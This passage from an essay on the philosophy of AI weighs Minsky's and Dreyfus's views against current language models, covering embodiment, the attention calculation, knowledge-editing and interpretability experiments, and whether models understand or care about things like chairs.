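Minsky's defenders can point out that he argued a sensible machine would need a very large store of knowledge, and that trained models have one. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites earlier work that found a language model can store roughly two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, two billion weights could hold the 4 billion bits that Landauer thought a person learns in a lifetime, and many models are larger. This comparison covers only the amount of knowledge. How well a model recalls something also depends on how often the topic comes up in its training text, and people seldom write down obvious facts, such as that a horse keeps the same head for life.

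Some philosophers and engineers now defend the view that a machine can do without a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence by four abilities:

1. It has goals and can tell better states from worse ones.
2. It can predict what comes next.
3. It understands causes.
4. It learns from experience.

They argue that language models already have the second without grounding, by which they mean a consistent tie between symbols and something outside them. The other three need grounding, because an agent must find out whether its actions worked, but the outside world it checks against can be digital. They imagine an agent on the internet that has to earn a certain sum in a fixed time, so its success is measured by the money it receives and not by what it claims. It sells small repairs to computer code, compares the income from each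 kind of work, and asks a helpful person to make bank transfers.

Such an agent could also deal in second-hand chairs. If buyers kept returning a low armchair because their elderly parents couldn't get out of it, the agent would learn to mention the seat height. The complaints would tie its words to human bodies. But Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, and reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. The concession matters more for chairs than for their own argument, because someone who wants to know whether a machine can understand sitting may not be satisfied with that reply.

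Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, takes the other side and holds that a body supplies structures a machine can't get from language alone. Children handle things before they can name them. Robots that learn from recorded movements mostly do the reverse, because engineers first train the robots' central model on text and pictures from the web and add the movements later. Bakshi calls this a developmental inversion, in which concepts such as "cup" and "gently" come mainly from other people's words. This difference matters only if the order of learning leaves a lasting gap. Bakshi admits that the strong claim, that no machine without a body can have general intelligence, goes beyond the evidence.

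Bodies may still matter even if a machine doesn't need one of its own, because people who sit in chairs wrote the captions, stories and complaints it learned from. This fits Collins's view that language depends more on the bodies of a community than on the body of each speaker, but not his doubt that computers could master language.

Minsky would also have to explain why the knowledge in trained models takes a form he hadn't proposed. He counted elements of knowledge, and asked for them to be properly organised. Nobody has counted such elements in a trained model, so we don't yet know whether a model that behaves sensibly has a hundred thousand, thirty million or none.

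### Context as calculation

Most language models today are transformers, networks built around a calculation called attention, which lets each word affect how the model represents the others. Attention is the best evidence that computation can handle context without a list of facts about contexts.

Take the sentence "The committee thanked the chair." The model starts with a vector for each word, which at first is the same whether "chair" means a person or a piece of furniture. From the vector for "chair" it calculates a second vector, the query. From each word *j* it calculates a key, *k*ⱼ, and a value. The weight that "chair" gives to word *j* is

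*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / [exp(*q* · *k*₁ / √*d*) + … + exp(*q* · *k*ₙ / √*d*)],

where *q* is the query, *d* is the number of entries in each key, and the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose, to keep the example small, that only three words count and that their scores before the exponential are 3 for "committee", 1 for "thanked" and 0 for "the". The weights are then about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The model mixes the three values in these proportions and uses the result to revise the vector for "chair", which moves towards the sense of a person who runs meetings. In "The carpenter mended the chair", the same calculation would move it the other way.

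A transformer does this many times in parallel, with different queries and keys, and repeats it in each layer. The words determine one another's meanings, much as the parts and the room did in the example of the half-open door. Training set the weights, so no programmer chose which clues to use or how much each should count, and the calculation can use combinations of words that nobody foresaw. The model doesn't have to identify a wider context before it starts, so the regress of contexts doesn't arise in the form that Dreyfus gave it.

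Transformers do not handle context perfectly. *ProRAC* (2025) examines how language models reason about actions and sorts their mistakes into types that closely match three old problems in symbolic AI, the frame, qualification and ramification problems. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, such as the cushion moving with the chair. The best model in these tests, DeepSeek-V3, is well behind current ones. The errors suggest that training hasn't eliminated the problems McCarthy worked on, though a model that occasionally makes such mistakes is in a better position than a program that needs hundreds of frame axioms before it can start.

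A more basic objection is that a model's weights are a finite list, which anyone with the file could print out. The list would contain everything the model uses to deal with chairs. If so, somebody has written the context down after all.

This is true of meaning (b), since a finite list of numbers and a short program are enough to do whatever the model can do. But Minsky's elements were facts about things or links between them, and a single weight is neither. A weight of 0.0173 in the thirtieth layer, for example, is not a claim about chairs that anyone could check against a chair. It is closer to the instructions in Papert's sealed machine. The objection would help Minsky only if the numbers could be sorted into groups that each amount to one fact.

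### Whether the weights contain separate facts

Dreyfus and Dreyfus had considered a version of this idea in 1988. One can treat each unit of a trained network as a detector for whatever inputs switch it on, and invent a name for that set of inputs. The network's knowledge then becomes a long list of statements about features with strange names. They replied that teaching the network one more association would change what some units detect, so the features are not fixed elements on which to build a theory. In 1992 Dreyfus added the case of NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud by processing seven characters at a time. Researchers trained it from several random starting points and looked for features shared by all the successful versions, but found none.

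Present methods allow a more direct test, because researchers can alter a few weights and see which of the model's answers change. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) breaks a small model, GPT-2, into simple components and traces two facts, that Kobe Bryant played basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Ninety-six components were active, about one per cent of the model. Two responded only to parts of Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". When the researchers suppressed the components for one athlete, the model became much less likely to name his sport, while its answer for the other athlete was largely unaffected.

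*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports something similar for single units in larger models. Reversing the effect of one unit made a model much worse at recalling facts about one person or place, but its writing stayed fluent and its recall of other people and places hardly changed. Switching on a single unit often made the model recall facts about the matching person or place. This is the best evidence for separable storage, but the results were clear and consistent only in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other models tested. The unit also gives access to everything the model can recall about somebody, so it is more like a folder label than one of Minsky's links.

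Other results suggest that facts are spread out. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that a model relies on different weights for the same fact when the task changes, and *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The direction of the question also matters. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent, although a person would call these one fact. A successful edit doesn't prove that researchers have found where a fact was stored, because, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* notes, an edit can change a fact at a point in the network where the model doesn't store it.

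Roi Cohen and colleagues designed a test called RippleEdits to check whether an edited model also handles related facts correctly. Suppose researchers edit a model so that Ann has a sister named Ruth. The model should now also answer that Ruth has a sister named Ann, and that Ruth is an aunt of Ann's son. If it can say where Ruth works, it should be able to say where a sister of Ann's works. It should give the same answers when the question uses Ann's nickname. It should still name Ann's other sister, Joan, and give Ann's correct date of birth.

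*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the test to models that fill in blanked-out words across a whole passage, using 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. On logical consequences, the model LLaDA scored 33 per cent and the model Dream 50 per cent. These scores come from only nine and eight facts respectively, because the test covers logical consequences for only some of the edited facts, and the researchers counted only facts that both editing methods under comparison had changed successfully. On each part of the test, the two models scored within or above the range of two ordinary language models. Cohen and colleagues had found that stating the new fact in the prompt works better than editing the weights, so a model seems to draw consequences more reliably from something it has just read than from an altered weight.

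The low scores are closer to evidence against meaning (c), that no item has a meaning apart from the others. In a card index, changing Ann's card leaves Ruth's card as it was, so missing consequences are what one would expect if facts were stored separately with nothing to connect them. Evidence for (c) would be an edit that unavoidably disturbs other facts, and there is some evidence of this too. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict such side effects from how entangled a model's representations of different facts are, which would make no sense if each fact had its own compartment. In 2007 Dreyfus quoted Freeman's view that a brain changes its whole store slightly with each new experience, whereas a computer's memory keeps its items apart. Trained networks are somewhere between the two in this respect, although they are computer programs.

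Claim (c) is about meaning, but these experiments are about storage. Two facts can share the same weights and still make sense as separate sentences. The experiments also use the easiest material for Minsky, such as names, sports and relatives. In the case of Ann and Ruth, one can list most of what should change. But to edit a model so that people stand on chairs instead of sitting on them, researchers would have to decide what happens to cushions, armrests, the height of desks, the phrase "take a seat", the layout of theatres and the reason for offering a chair to someone who is tired. Nobody could say where the list ends, and it is far from clear that "people stand on chairs" would still be about chairs. Dreyfus had this kind of dependence in mind, and no test of facts about athletes can rule it out.

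Holism may help explain why training works. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a model can learn many of these relations from text. If "chair" gets its meaning from its relations to tables, tiredness and guests, as Dreyfus thought, then a method that learns all the relations together has an advantage over one that enters them one at a time. So although holism was a reason to expect Cyc to struggle, it was not enough by itself to expect the same of a network.

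### Relevance without care

On the remaining reading, the models succeed without understanding. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that attention can pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve. But attention does this by multiplying vectors, and nothing is at stake for the model. It lacks what Heidegger called care. Things matter to people because their own lives are at issue, as a chair matters to somebody whose back hurts.

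Shakeri adds a distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity. A model can assign one interpretation a probability of 60 per cent and another 40, but Shakeri holds that it can't recognise that some situations call for a commitment instead. An example might be a waiting room with one free chair when a pregnant woman and a man on crutches come in together. More information about them might not settle who should have the chair, and whoever offers it has to live with the choice. But a model can describe this dilemma quite well. If that doesn't count as recognising it, the distinction depends on whether the model cares, rather than on any mistake it makes.

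Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, make a related criticism in terms engineers could use. They follow Dreyfus in holding that an organism's needs determine which of countless similarities are relevant to it. A language model gets its standard of success from outside, first from human text and then from people's judgments. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, comes closer to experience because the program finds out what its own actions lead to, but a programmer still chooses the rewards. They borrow the example of a system that has learned the order of traffic lights and can predict that red follows yellow, but has no basis for responding when the light breaks.

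This describes a purely passive predictor better than a model that acts, reads the result and tries again. A standard also may not have to come from within, since children learn from their parents where they are allowed to sit long before they care about the reasons. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that their ideas are not yet precise enough to test, and they leave open whether a software agent with tools could count as having a body.

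Some critics do make predictions. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that a model will produce fluent falsehoods because its words refer only to other words, with no sense of time or consequence to constrain them. Their example is a request to explain what Aristotle learned from Galileo, who was born nearly two thousand years after Aristotle died. They concede that the best models are now less likely to make this kind of mistake, but regard the improvement as a filter that hides the defect. That makes the theory hard to test, because if errors confirm it and corrections only hide the defect, right answers can't count against it.

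*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports an argument by Pinell, based on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, that language models have not acquired natural language because they lack a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Including genuine understanding in the list assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The last two items are more interesting. A community and its history make a chair in a Zen monastery the abbot's chair, although a visitor can learn from a book not to sit in it.

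Research on the brain suggests a less absolute distinction. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) proposes that the brain's language system builds only a shallow meaning from the statistics of language, which other systems that model objects, places and other people's minds then fill in. On this view, someone who reads "She sank into the chair" gets a rough sense from the language system and uses the other systems to infer that the chair is soft and she is probably tired. Experiments can establish piece by piece whether a trained model has anything equivalent to those other systems. The tests of affordances and improvised uses are a start, and their mixed results suggest that the models of 2024 and 2025 had part of what people have.

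Experiments can't settle whether a model cares. A critic who defines understanding to include care can still deny that any present machine understands a chair, but can no longer cite the machine's mistakes as the reason.
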